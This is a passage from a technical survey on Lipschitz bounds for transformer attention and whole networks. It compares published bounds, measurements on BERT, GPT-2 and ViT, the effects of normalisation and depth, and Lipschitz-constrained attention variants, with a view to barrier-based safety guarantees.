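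The last regime keeps n fixed and makes the token vectors' norms very large. Unless two tokens tie for the highest score, each softmax then puts nearly all its weight on one token. The other weights shrink exponentially while the factor R² in the key and query terms grows only quadratically, so both terms vanish, leaving only the value term. The local constant therefore approaches at most ‖V‖√n, and it is of this order when a constant fraction of the other tokens attend to the same token. The result also holds for masked attention.

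The limit does not give a bound on the ball. In the example with 999 tokens, the lone token's score is higher by 6.9, which is just enough to offset the number of other tokens, so it gets about half the weight rather than nearly all of it. Castin and colleagues themselves call the regime oversimplified, because each row of a real attention matrix usually has more than one weight well above zero.

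### Bounds that use the attention weights

Yudin and colleagues take account of the attention weights at the actual input. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the tokens, and P the matrix of attention weights. Their Theorem 3 bounds the norm of the Jacobian at X by

‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖A‖·‖X‖² · maxᵢ ‖diag(Pᵢ) − PᵢPᵢᵀ‖),

where Pᵢ is the row of weights for token i. The value term contributes ‖P‖. The key and query terms each contain the softmax Jacobian once and the token matrix twice, which explains the factor 2 and the square.

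To evaluate the softmax factor cheaply, they prove that it is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights in the row. The proof looks at the eigenvector y for the largest eigenvalue λ. Its coordinates sum to zero, and only the one that belongs to p₁ is positive. The first row of the eigenvalue equation then gives

λ = p₁ · (1 − p₁ + Σⱼ pⱼ·(−yⱼ)/y₁), with the sum running over j ≥ 2.

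The numbers −yⱼ/y₁ in the sum are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the sum is an average of the remaining weights and is at most p₂.

For attention weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the estimate from Yudin and colleagues is 0.0198, which is exact. A standard theorem on eigenvalues gives p₁, or 0.99, which is about 50 times too large. The estimate 2p₁(1 − p₁), which Nair used, is also exact here, but it is about twice the true value when attention is uniform over many tokens. Yudin and colleagues compared all three on ViT-L, a large image transformer, averaging over heads, layers and ImageNet photographs. The mean relative error was 0.035 for their estimate, 0.85 for 2p₁(1 − p₁) and 20.19 for p₁, which means p₁ was on average about 21 times the true value.

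The softmax factor is close to zero when one token has nearly all the weight, because a small change in the scores then hardly alters the weights. When attention is uniform over n tokens, the factor is 1/n, which is also close to zero for very large n, because each weight is small and can change only a little.

Since ‖X‖² can be as large as nR², the full bound under uniform attention is ‖V‖(1 + 2S), because the factors n and 1/n cancel. This bound still grows quadratically in R. It must, because the proof that attention has no global Lipschitz constant uses a token with exactly uniform weights. Concentrated attention can make the second part of the bound arbitrarily small, but ‖P‖ approaches √n if all the tokens concentrate their attention on the same one.

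Taking the maximum over rows is a weakness on long texts, because a single token that splits its attention evenly between two others raises the factor to its maximum of ½ for the whole head. Such rows seem to occur in practice, since Nair measured values very close to ½ on real attention scores.

A guarantee for a region also requires the largest value of the bound over that region. Yudin and colleagues note that continuity extends their result to some neighbourhood of X, but the size of that neighbourhood would depend on how fast the attention weights change. Over the whole ball, the only limits guaranteed to hold are ‖P‖ ≤ √n, ‖X‖² ≤ nR² and a softmax factor of ½. These give a bound of ‖V‖(√n + nS), which grows linearly with n.

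### One case worked through

The table compares the bounds for ‖V‖ = 1, S = 100 and n = 1,000. It also includes an older bound from Specformer, a 2024 method for training vision transformers. In Yudin and colleagues' version, that bound is n(n + 1)‖X‖_F²·(‖V‖·‖W_Q‖·‖W_K‖ + ‖V‖), where ‖X‖_F² is the sum of all squared token lengths. When the tokens lie in a ball of radius R, this sum can reach nR², so the bound grows with the cube of n. The table's figure for this bound assumes R = 1.

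| Bound | Value |
|---|---|
| Specformer | more than 10^11 |
| Mean-field, as stated | 2 × 10^89 |
| Mean-field, with the limit on total attention | 3 × 10^45 |
| Attention-dependent, largest value on the ball | 100,000 |
| Attention-dependent, uniform weights | 201 |
| General √n bound, as stated | 11,000 |
| General √n bound, as its proof gives it | 5,500 |
| Yudin and colleagues' √n bound | 6,400 |
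| Sum of the three norms | 3,300 |
| Maximum token norm | 201 |
| Lower bound, rotation example | 1,580 |
| Lower bound √(n − 1)/2, where its condition holds | 16 |

The lower bound of 16 holds if γR² ≥ 3.45, but S = 100 does not imply this. If A is a positive multiple of the identity, γR² is 12.5 and the full formula gives almost 32. When V is the identity, however, the construction from the proof that attention has no global Lipschitz constant gives about 100 for any A. It places one token at zero and the others at opposite ends of the ball, along the direction that Aᵀ stretches most.

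Raising the sequence length n from 1,000 to 100,000 multiplies the √n bounds by 10, multiplies Specformer's bound by a million, and leaves the mean-field and maximum-norm bounds unchanged. The √n bounds also grow in proportion to S. At S = 1,000, which is still within the range estimated for BERT and GPT-2, the general bound as stated is about 110,000.

The effect of a loose bound depends on how it is used. Meyer and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant L of a transformer to bound how many examples a model can learn from a prompt of a given length. Their bound depends on the logarithm of L, so replacing 3,300 with 11,000 raises that logarithm by only 1.2. In a barrier argument that extends a condition from samples to a region, the required margin is proportional to L, apart from a small constant, so the same change more than triples the margin.

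### Measurements on text and images

Castin and colleagues measured local Lipschitz constants in BERT and GPT-2, models with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and a width of 768. For every even length from 2 to 100 tokens, they took ten separate passages from *Alice in Wonderland* or a collection of news articles. They ran each passage through the model, recorded the vectors entering one attention layer, and computed the norm of that layer's Jacobian, including all heads.

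The Jacobian is too large to write out in full, since for 1,000 tokens of width 4,096 it would have about 17 trillion entries. Its greatest stretch was instead estimated by power iteration, which starts from a random direction and repeatedly multiplies it by the Jacobian and its transpose until it settles on the direction the Jacobian stretches most. Automatic differentiation can do each multiplication without forming the full matrix. Stopping early gives an estimate that is too low, so the result can't serve as an upper bound.

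The measured constant grew roughly like n^(1/4) in BERT, with and without masking, and in a randomly initialised GPT-2. From 2 to 100 tokens, this rate multiplies the constant by 2.7, whereas √n growth would multiply it by 7.1. The exponent is fitted to measurements and has no theory behind it, and 100 tokens is very short by current standards, so applying it to long prompts is a guess.

The worst-case rate was tested on inputs built from eigenvectors of one head's query–key matrix, following the proof of the lower bound. On these inputs, the local Lipschitz constant grew like √n. An earlier attempt to increase the constant by gradient ascent gave poor results because the search got stuck. For the two BERT models, the constructed token vectors had lengths of 15.5 and 21.5, close to the averages on real text. For the randomly initialised GPT-2, √n growth required vectors of length 100, and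 shorter ones gave slower growth. That length is 3.6 times what LayerNorm allows at initialisation, so no text could produce the constructed inputs in this model.

In pretrained GPT-2, by contrast, the Lipschitz constant could grow faster than √n on real text. The theorem holds R fixed, but the average norm of GPT-2's token vectors after LayerNorm changed with the length of the passage, so the faster growth does not contradict the theorem. Castin and colleagues attribute that change to GPT-2's learned position vectors, which the model adds to its input to mark word order. The correlation is suggestive, but they did not test the explanation by altering the position vectors. BERT also learns its position vectors but did not show the effect, so learned positions can't be the whole explanation.

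Yudin and colleagues computed the true norm in every head and layer of ViT-L on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, each a sequence of 196 tokens. Across all heads and layers, their attention-dependent bound was closer to the true norm than the general √n bound and Specformer's bound. Part of this advantage arises because they evaluate their bound at each picture's actual attention weights, while the √n bound covers every sequence in the ball. They also use their bound in a training penalty, JaSMin, that discourages sensitive attention patterns.

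They repeated the comparison on the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL-4B, a more recent model, with 100 pictures of 1,500 tokens each. Their bound was again the smallest. The true norm required too much computation at this length, so the experiment ranks the bounds without measuring how loose they are.

*Chaos in reason* (2026) describes the same kind of power iteration for the attention Jacobian of language models that reason step by step, with 50 iterations per estimate. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) instead estimates how strongly a model can shrink the distance between two different prompts. It tests Qwen and LLaMA-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on prompts of 16 to 512 tokens. For the pairs that are hardest to separate, the shrinking tends to get stronger as prompts get longer, especially in the larger models. A model can shrink some distances and stretch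 others, so these estimates give no upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

### Where the looseness lies

The constants account for little of the gap between bounds and measurements. In the worked case, replacing the published general bound with the sum of the three norms lowers the bound by a factor of 3.3. The rotation example shows that no valid bound that depends only on ‖V‖, S and n could lower it by more than another factor of about 2.

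The bound's √n growth is also correct for the ball as a whole, since both the eigenvector construction and the rotation example reach that rate. It is faster than the n^(1/4) growth observed on the BERT passages. If both rates held from 100 to 10,000 tokens, the ratio of the bound to the measured sensitivity would grow by another factor of about 3.

The dependence on R leaves more room for improvement. S describes the worst case, in which tokens point in the direction that A stretches most and lie on opposite sides of the ball. If all the tokens in a sequence lie within a distance r of one another, and Axᵢ and Aᵀxᵢ always have length at most ρ, then rρ can replace S in the bounds on the local constant. Castin and colleagues state a similar result that limits only the length of Axᵢ, which is not enough. For example, let the tokens be (10, 0) and (−10, 0), let A send (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (1,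 0) to zero, and let V be the identity. Then Axᵢ is zero for both tokens and the formula in that result gives a bound of 2.4, but moving the first token by a small t in the second coordinate changes its output by about 100t.

Nobody has shown that text can produce the constructed inputs for the trained models. Castin and colleagues feed them directly into the attention layer. The version with tokens at Ru and Ru/2 can't arise after RMSNorm, which puts tokens on an ellipsoid centred at zero, with only one point in each direction. The versions with opposite tokens and the rotation example satisfy this constraint. They still require hundreds of tokens with nearly identical vectors, and position information usually makes even repeated words differ. An attacker would not need to reproduce these inputs exactly, because attention is almost as steep at nearby inputs. Without a proof that no prompt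 comes close to such inputs, a guarantee has to use the worst case on the ball.

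## From one attention layer to a whole transformer

A barrier argument needs a Lipschitz constant for one step. The constant has to cover one attention block and one MLP block if a step is a layer, or the whole network if a step is a token. The known rules for combining blocks give a finite bound in both cases, but the bound grows exponentially with depth.

### Residual connections and depth

A residual connection computes x + g(x). The identity has Lipschitz constant 1, so if g has constant L, the residual connection has a constant of at most 1 + L by the sum rule. By the product rule, N such blocks in a row have a constant of at most (1 + L)^N.

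A transformer with 32 layers has 64 of these blocks. If each has L = 10, the bound is 11^64, or about 4 × 10^66. L = 10 is optimistic, since the useful bounds for one attention layer ran into the thousands. The bound for only the last twelve layers, which come after the state that BarrierSteer edits in Llama-2-7B, is about 10^25. Even L = 1 gives 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19, for all 64 blocks. Every L would have to be below 0.037 to keep that bound below 10.

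The bound is large mainly because of g, rather than the added 1. If g stretches some vector tenfold, adding the vector itself changes the length of the result by at most the vector's own length, so the block's true constant is at least 9, and 9^64 is still about 10^61.

Multiplying out (1 + L)^64 gives one term for every path through the network, where a path either passes through or skips each block. Luo and colleagues prove a general version for networks without loops. They multiply the constants along each path from input to output, and show that the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the sum of these products over all paths. They also give a second bound, which multiplies the constants of successive sections, and describe it as significantly tighter. For a residual stack the two bounds are equal, because every path passes through the junctions between blocks, so the sum factorises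 there.

The product rule also requires the same norm throughout. In the Euclidean norm over the whole sequence, each attention bound contains a factor of about √n, and 32 such factors multiply to n^16, or 10^48 for 1,000 tokens. In the maximum token norm, the attention bound does not depend on n, and an MLP block has the same constant for a sequence as for a single token. Doing the whole calculation in the maximum token norm and converting at the end is therefore better, because it introduces only one factor of √n, about 32 for 1,000 tokens.

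### Normalisation

RMSNorm without a stabilising term is discontinuous at zero. A tiny vector and its negative are almost the same input, but RMSNorm stretches both to length √d in opposite directions. LayerNorm without a stabilising term is discontinuous at every vector whose coordinates are all equal, such as (100, 100, 100), because subtracting the mean leaves zero. LayerNorm is therefore sensitive to small changes when the standard deviation of the coordinates is small, even if the coordinates themselves are large. *LipsFormer* (2023), a design for Lipschitz image transformers, replaces LayerNorm with a version that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

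Implementations usually add a small number ε before dividing. For RMSNorm, the divisor is then

s = √(|x|²/d + ε),

and with all learned scales equal to 1, the Jacobian is

(1/s) · (I − xxᵀ/(d·s²)).

The matrix in brackets never stretches a vector, so the norm is at most 1/s, and s is at least √ε. The global constant is therefore 1/√ε, or 316 for ε = 10^-5 and 1,000 for ε = 10^-6. RMSNorm reaches it at x = 0, and LayerNorm has the same constant. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) also finds both normalisers globally Lipschitz when ε is included, but without ε it must assume that their inputs stay away from zero. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) gives √d/√ε, which is 64 times as large at a width of 4,096, because it adds ε to the sum of the squares instead of their mean.

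*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that normalisation keeps attention's inputs on a fixed ellipsoid. Normalisation also multiplies a small change in the hidden state by up to 1/s before it reaches attention. This makes the block ten times less sensitive at s = 10 and a hundred times more sensitive at s = 0.01. If attention and the MLP each have constant 10 on normalised inputs, the bound for a block over all hidden states is 1 + 10 · 316, or about 3,163, and multiplying the bounds for 64 blocks gives about 10^224.

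Castin and colleagues leave this factor out when they fold the learned scales into the attention matrices and apply their bound with R = 1 to normalisation and attention together. Rescaling a token x to length 1 has a local Lipschitz constant of 1/|x|, so omitting the factor is valid only if every token has length at least 1 before normalisation.

Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, measured the effect in a small transformer of width 32 that applies one block repeatedly to 16 tokens. As Buehlmaier shrank the normaliser's input by factors down to 0.003, the block's local Lipschitz constant ranged from 0.24 to 981. The product of this constant and the smallest token spread stayed between 2.2 and 4.2, close to the predicted inverse relation. The model adds the prompt's embedding again before every pass. When only the hidden state shrank and the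 embedding kept its normal size, the constant levelled off near 4. Adding the embedding therefore gives some protection, but a hidden state equal to minus the embedding would still make their sum zero.

The large factor reflects real sensitivity in some transformers, not just a loose bound. Consider 32 attention blocks with RMSNorm, ε = 10^-5, V equal to the identity and no MLPs. For a one-token sequence, attention returns the normalised token, so near h = 0 each block maps h to about h + 316h. The derivative of the whole stack at zero is therefore 317^32, or about 10^80. Real prompts may never produce a hidden state of zero, but a proof has to rule out states near it.

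This is difficult because an upper bound on each block's output does not prevent cancellation. One can compute the smallest spread among the embeddings, since the vocabulary is finite. But if that spread is 1 and each block can add a vector of spread 0.5, two blocks might bring the hidden state to zero.

For larger changes, bounding the size of each block's output gives a tighter bound than the Lipschitz constant does. If every block's output has norm at most B, two hidden states at distance r are at most r + 2NB apart after N blocks. With N = 64 and B = 64, that is r + 8,192. The Lipschitz bound, 4 × 10^66 · r, is smaller only if r is below about 2 × 10^-63.

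### MLP blocks

If an MLP uses GELU instead of ReLU, its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the norms of its two weight matrices and GELU's maximum slope. GELU multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, so its slope is Φ(z) + z·φ(z), where φ is the standard normal density. The slope is largest at z = √2, where it is about 1.1289.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) divides GELU by 1.1289 so that its Lipschitz constant is 1. The MLP's constant is then at most the product of its two matrix norms. The paper's formula divides this product by 1.1289 again, so the resulting bound is slightly too small. For example, if both matrices are the number 1, the MLP is just the rescaled GELU, which has slope 1 at √2, but the formula gives a bound of 0.886. Correcting this raises the bound for a transformer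 with twelve MLP blocks by at most a factor of 4.3.

Gated MLPs are more sensitive. They compute W_out(a ⊙ b), where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, b = W_up x, and a is the result of applying Swish to W_gate x. Swish is a smooth activation with constant 1.1, and it never increases the size of a number. On inputs of length at most R, the coordinates of a and b are at most ‖W_gate‖R and ‖W_up‖R, so changing one factor at a time gives a bound of

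2.1 · ‖W_out‖ · ‖W_gate‖ · ‖W_up‖ · R.

If all three norms are 1 and R = 64, this is 134, compared with 1.13 for a GELU MLP whose matrices have norm 1.

### Bounding a transformer in two passes

Newhouse and colleagues remove normalisation so that every operation is Lipschitz on bounded inputs. Nothing then resets the length of a token vector between blocks, so they have to bound the inputs another way. Their procedure goes through the network twice, using only the norms of the weight matrices, and the resulting bound holds for every prompt. They measure the size of a token by the root mean square of its coordinates, and the size of a sequence by that of its largest token.

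The first pass bounds the size of the tokens, starting from embeddings of size at most 1. Attention averages tokens, so it can enlarge the largest token by a factor of at most the product of the norms of its value and output matrices. An MLP can enlarge a token by a factor of at most the product of its two matrix norms, divided by 1.1289. The division is correct here because GELU never increases the size of a number.

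The second pass starts with a Lipschitz constant K = 1 and updates it at each of the same blocks. At each block, it computes the constant L for tokens of the size found in the first pass, then multiplies K by the factor for the residual connection. This pass has to come second because the attention bound depends on the sizes of the queries, keys and values. Once these are large enough, the bound grows with the square of the token size.

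Newhouse and colleagues also change the residual connection to a weighted average, following earlier work by Large and others:

((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x),

where N is the number of residual connections. Suppose N = 24 and each block can enlarge a token by a factor of 4. The averaged connection then enlarges it by at most 23/24 + 4/24 = 1.125. After 22 blocks the bound on the token size is 13.3, so the last attention block can have a Lipschitz bound about 178 times that of the first, even with identical weights.

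In a model with normalisation, R already bounds the inputs to attention, which would simplify part of the first pass. But the first pass would also need a lower bound on the spread of the hidden states, which matrix norms alone do not provide.

### When averaging controls the depth

If every block has Lipschitz constant 1, so does the weighted average, and so does the whole stack at any depth. An ordinary residual connection lacks this property. For example, if block(x) = x, each layer doubles its input.

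Averaging also helps with steeper blocks. If each has constant L ≥ 1, the stack has a constant of at most

(1 + (L − 1)/N)^N ≤ e^(L−1).

For L = 10 and N = 64, this is about 4,500 instead of 4 × 10^66, and it stays below 8,104 for any number of blocks.

A bound that does not depend on depth needs a single Lipschitz constant L that holds for every block. Newhouse and colleagues scale down the attention scores, which gives attention a Lipschitz constant of 1, but only while its queries, keys and values have size at most 1. If the weight norms exceed 1, the tokens can grow from block to block, and L grows with them, so the bound depends on depth again. Newhouse and colleagues could not reach high accuracy without relaxing the limit on weight norms.

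Averaging cannot be added to a model after training, because it changes what the model computes. Dividing the hidden states by a constant after each layer, and adjusting later layers to compensate, would not make a barrier proof easier, because it would shrink every distance to the border of the safe set as well as the Lipschitz constant. The benefit has to come from training a model that works with less sensitive blocks.

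### Why the product is too large

The product bound is exact only if each block's largest output change points in the direction that the next block stretches most. Suppose each of 64 blocks has the Jacobian 10·uvᵀ, so that it responds only to changes along the unit vector v and turns them into changes ten times as large along the unit vector u. If u and v are equal and all blocks share the same vector, the residual stack multiplies a change along it by 11^64. If instead all 128 vectors are perpendicular to one another, which is possible in 4,096 dimensions, no block responds to another block's output, so paths through two or more blocks contribute nothing. The constant of the whole stack is then about 10.1, the same as for one of these residual blocks.

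Measurements on language models are closer to the second case. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) compares the most-stretched directions of adjacent blocks and finds their alignment close to random, except in the middle layers of the trained model OLMo, where it peaks at 3.8 times the random baseline. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) describes a related test that can compare the output directions of one block with the input directions of another. Such measurements apply only to the inputs tested, so they can explain why the product is loose but can't replace it in a proof.

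*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) compared the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds with nearly exact values for the whole network. The tests used ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer, trained on two-dimensional data, where a grid search can find the steepest point fairly reliably. The paper's own method, SeqLip, takes neighbouring weight matrices in pairs and searches for the pattern of active neurons that best aligns each pair.

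| Layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product is 5 times the grid-search value for four layers and over 1,100 times for ten. Scaman and Virmaux calculate how much of this gap misalignment alone could explain in an idealised case where each matrix has one dominant direction and these directions are random. A ReLU layer can keep or delete each coordinate, and the dominant directions of the matrices on either side overlap most when it keeps only the coordinates where they have the same sign. In high dimensions this overlap is 1/π, so each activation layer makes the product about three times too large. The factor can be smaller for real networks, because other directions also matter and training may align the matrices.

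SeqLip's estimate for ten layers is still 144 times too large. One reason is that it chooses the worst activation pattern separately for each pair of matrices, even though there may be no single input that produces all of these patterns. The product rule has the same weakness. For example, let f rise from 0 to 1 with slope 10 and be flat elsewhere, and let g have slope 10 between 2 and 2.1 and be flat elsewhere. The product bound is 100, but g(f(x)) is constant because f never reaches the steep part of g. In a transformer, the product bound assumes that one prompt can bring every attention layer to its steepest inputs, which requires distant tokens to share the attention in a particular way at each layer.

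When a single block is repeated, the total amplification can also be much smaller than the product of the bounds for each pass. Buehlmaier gives the example of a matrix with 0.9 twice on the diagonal and 5 in the upper right corner. Its norm is about 5.2, so the product rule gives a bound of 4 × 10^45 for 64 applications, but together they multiply no vector's length by more than 0.42. At every resting state checked in the models that kept the same fraction of each coordinate from pass to pass, Buehlmaier found that one pass could amplify a small disturbance but repeated passes eventually removed it. A barrier guarantee has to hold at every step, so eventual decay is not enough. In the matrix example, the amplification rises to about 19 after nine or ten applications before it falls.

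No polynomial-time method can close the gap for all networks unless P = NP. Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the exact Euclidean constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extend this to every p-norm. With two hidden layers, even approximating the constant to within a fixed factor is NP-hard. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) rules out good polynomial-time approximations in two other norms under a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. These are worst-case results, so a much better bound may still be computable for a particular trained model.

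## Attention variants and training methods with a guaranteed constant

Computing a tight Lipschitz constant for an arbitrary trained transformer is intractable, so several groups have changed the attention formula or the training procedure to guarantee a bound by design. Some of the resulting attention layers have small constants on all inputs. But among whole language models at 145 million parameters, the one with a small bound predicts text poorly, and those that predict it well have bounds above 10^100.

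### Scores based on distance

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a squared distance. In their L2 self-attention, one matrix W produces both the queries and the keys, zⱼ = W xⱼ, and token i gives token j the weight

Pᵢⱼ ∝ exp(−|zᵢ − zⱼ|²/√k).

The layer averages the vectors zⱼ with these weights, then applies Wᵀ/√k, a value matrix V and an output matrix O. W maps a token of width d to only k numbers, so it discards most directions. If the layer averaged xⱼ instead of zⱼ, tokens far apart in a discarded direction could share the attention, which is what makes dot-product attention steep.

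With a single matrix for queries and keys, every token has a score of 0 for itself and a score of at most 0 for the others. Write uⱼ = |zᵢ − zⱼ|²/√k. Token j then has e^(−uⱼ) times the weight that token i gives itself, so distant tokens hardly count, and the weighted average of the uⱼ cannot exceed a number m that depends only on the sequence length. In the worst case all n − 1 other tokens have uⱼ = m + 1, and m solves

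m·e^(m+1) = n − 1.

This gives m = 4.4 for 1,000 tokens and 8.4 for 100,000, so m grows slightly more slowly than ln n. The largest score S = ‖A‖R² plays the same role in the bounds for dot-product attention, but unlike m, it grows with the norm of the token vectors.

If no zⱼ moves by more than a small distance t, the score of token j changes by at most about 4t·|zᵢ − zⱼ|/√k. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average then moves by at most 4mt through the scores, and by at most t through the values. In the maximum token norm, one head therefore has a constant of at most

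(4m + 1) · ‖W‖² · ‖V‖ · ‖O‖ / √k

on all sequences of n tokens. If the weight factors multiply to 1, this is 19 for 1,000 tokens and 35 for 100,000.

Kim and colleagues give bounds in two other norms, O(log n) when distance means the largest change in any coordinate and O(√n log n) in the Euclidean norm over the sequence. Their Euclidean formula has ‖W‖ where it should have ‖W‖², so it is valid only if ‖W‖ is at most 1. For example, if W = 4 and V = O = k = 1, the layer multiplies two equal tokens by 16, but the formula gives a bound of 12.

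They also looked for a lower bound by numerically maximising the Jacobian norm for sequences of 100 to 1,000 single-number tokens, from 50 random starting points. The result grew at about the same rate as the upper bound but stayed below it. They left open whether the factor in the bound was too large or they had missed the steepest input. An explicit input shows that the factor is right. It has one token at 0, 500 tokens at 2.33 and 500 at −2.33, with all weights equal to 1. If the first token moves right and all the others move left at the same speed, the first output moves about 17 times as fast. The upper bound here is 18.7, and the same construction comes within 2 of the upper bound for every odd n.

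To measure how much a guaranteed constant hurts performance, Kim and colleagues trained character-level language models on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. The table gives the best test loss at a fixed learning rate (lower is better). In the contractive version, they also divided the attention output by its bound in the coordinate-wise norm, so that attention had a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in that norm.

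| Layers | Dot product | L2 | Contractive L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 6 | 1.021 | 1.023 | 1.103 |
| 8 | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.079 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
| 12 | failed | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 16 | failed | 1.027 | 1.029 |
| 18 | failed | 1.034 | 1.031 |

From six layers on, L2 attention performs almost as well as dot-product attention. The contractive version is clearly worse at equal depth, but with 16 layers it comes within 0.012 of the best dot-product model. The fixed learning rate favours the L2 models, since deep networks with dot-product attention usually need a carefully tuned schedule. Only the attention part is contractive. A residual connection around it can still double a change in the input, so the Lipschitz bound for the 16-layer model's attention blocks alone is 2^16, or about 65,000.

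Castin and colleagues suggest the same division for dot-product attention when the sequence length is fixed, as it is in image transformers. In the example with S = 100 and 1,000 tokens, the divisor would be 11,000, which would shrink the attention output to almost nothing unless training produced much smaller query and key matrices.

### Limiting the scores

*Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks* (Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux, 2021) introduces LipschitzNorm, which keeps the dot product but divides every score by the largest of uv, uw and vw. Here u is the square root of the sum of all squared query lengths, v is the length of the longest key and w is the length of the longest value. With queries, keys and values as separate inputs, the layer has a global Lipschitz constant of at most e^√3 + 2√6, about 10.6, in the Euclidean norm over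 the sequence. This bound does not depend on the number of tokens or the lengths of their vectors.

The drawback is that attention can hardly favor one token over another in a long sequence. No score of token i can exceed |qᵢ|/u in absolute value, where qᵢ is its query. For 1,000 queries of equal length, this bound is about 0.03, so the largest weight in a row is at most 7% above the smallest, and each token's output is nearly a plain average of the value vectors.

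This matters less for graph networks, for which Dasoulas and colleagues designed the method, because each node attends only to its neighbours. On Cora, a network of scientific papers, a graph attention network with 30 layers classified 29.5% of nodes correctly without LipschitzNorm and 69.3% with it. Residual connections alone gave 63.5%. In a 20-layer network without normalisation, gradients grew to about 10^8 during training, so the gain probably comes from making deep networks trainable.

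Mukherjee, Patro and Namboodiri (2021), in *Attentive Contractive Flow with Lipschitz Constrained Self-Attention*, put L2 attention and LipschitzNorm into image models that have to be invertible. They measured the bits needed per image dimension, where fewer is better. In one architecture, L2 attention raised the figure for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 3.28 to 3.34, while LipschitzNorm lowered it to 3.05. But on handwritten digits, L2 attention lowered the figure from 0.97 to 0.90, while LipschitzNorm raised it to 1.14. These experiments compare constrained attention with no attention, so they do not measure how the constraint itself affects the results. The guarantee also has a gap, because the attention block returns X + γ·g(X), where g has a constant of at most 1 and γ is a learned number. The block can therefore have a constant of 1 + |γ|, and the surrounding layers have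 to compensate for the excess.

*LipsFormer* limits the attention scores by using the cosine of the angle between query and key, multiplied by a scale factor. Computing the cosine means dividing by each vector's length, which, as with RMSNorm, gives a finite constant only if a small ε is added. Newhouse and colleagues point out that the official code may set ε to zero, in which case no bound exists, and that *LipsFormer* does not constrain the weight matrices during training. *LipsFormer* was designed for images, but they trained a version of it on text, which reached a bound of 10^130 and an accuracy of 30.1%.

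Pethick (2026), in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, uses Sinkhorn attention, which rescales the weights until every row and every column of the attention matrix sums to 1. No token can then receive more than a total attention of 1, so the averaging step never lengthens a sequence in the Euclidean norm, and the factor √n disappears. The bound is

(1 + 2B·e^(4B)) · ‖V‖ · ‖O‖,

where B depends on the query and key matrices and on the size of the normalised input. With ‖V‖ = ‖O‖ = 1, this is 1.3 for B = 0.1, about 110 for B = 1 and 5 billion for B = 5.

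Sinkhorn attention does not work with the causal mask that text generators use. Under this mask, the first token attends only to itself, with weight 1. Each column of the attention matrix must sum to 1, so no later token can attend to the first. The second token therefore also attends only to itself, and so on through the sequence.

### Attention as a gradient step

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, use the same matrix for scores and values, and subtract the attention output instead of adding it. A query x with context tokens y₁, …, yₙ becomes

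x − η · Σⱼ Pⱼ A yⱼ, with Pⱼ ∝ exp(x · Ayⱼ).

The attention sum is the gradient of the convex function ln Σⱼ exp(x · Ayⱼ) with respect to x, so the layer takes one gradient-descent step of size η on this function. The layer's Jacobian with respect to x is I − ηC, where C is the covariance matrix of the vectors Ayⱼ under the attention weights. If no Ayⱼ is longer than ρ, the eigenvalues of C lie between 0 and ρ². For η ≤ 2/ρ², the eigenvalues of I − ηC lie between −1 and 1, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz in x in the Euclidean norm. This holds for any number of context tokens if they stay in the bounded region used to compute ρ. A similar argument shows that the MLP x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b) is 1-Lipschitz on all inputs if τ ≤ 2/‖W‖².

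Updates get smaller as attention gets sharper, because the layer can move x by at most ηρ, which is at most 2/ρ. If ρ is 10, making A ten times as large raises ρ to 100 and cuts the largest possible update from 0.2 to 0.02.

The constant of 1 also assumes a fixed context, but in self-attention the query is one of the context tokens. Suppose tokens are single numbers between −1 and 1, with A = −1 and η = 2. For a context of one token y, the layer returns x + 2y, which has constant 1 in x if y is fixed. If y is the same token as x, the layer returns 3x, which has constant 3.

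For sequences in a ball of radius R, the estimates used for dot-product attention bound the Lipschitz constant by 3 + 2/S in the maximum token norm at the largest permitted step. Over 32 such layers, the product of these bounds exceeds 3^32, about 2 × 10^15. With steps 32 times smaller and S = 100 in every layer, the product for the attention layers is about 7, but each attention layer can then move a token by at most 1/(16ρ).

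Furuya and colleagues prove that networks of this type can approximate any function that takes a context and a query from a bounded region, returns a single number, and has Lipschitz constant 1 in the query and some constant C in the context. The distance between two contexts is the average distance that tokens must move to turn one into the other. For every ε > 0, some network with the same two constants is within ε of the function everywhere.

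The theorem does not limit the size of this network. It also allows unconstrained linear maps at the start and end, and covers only networks whose overall Lipschitz constants are small enough, so the weights alone do not guarantee those constants. Furuya and colleagues add that the region each layer needs is hard to determine in practice, and that the proof does not extend to vector outputs, such as a language model's scores for the next token.

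### Limiting the weights during training

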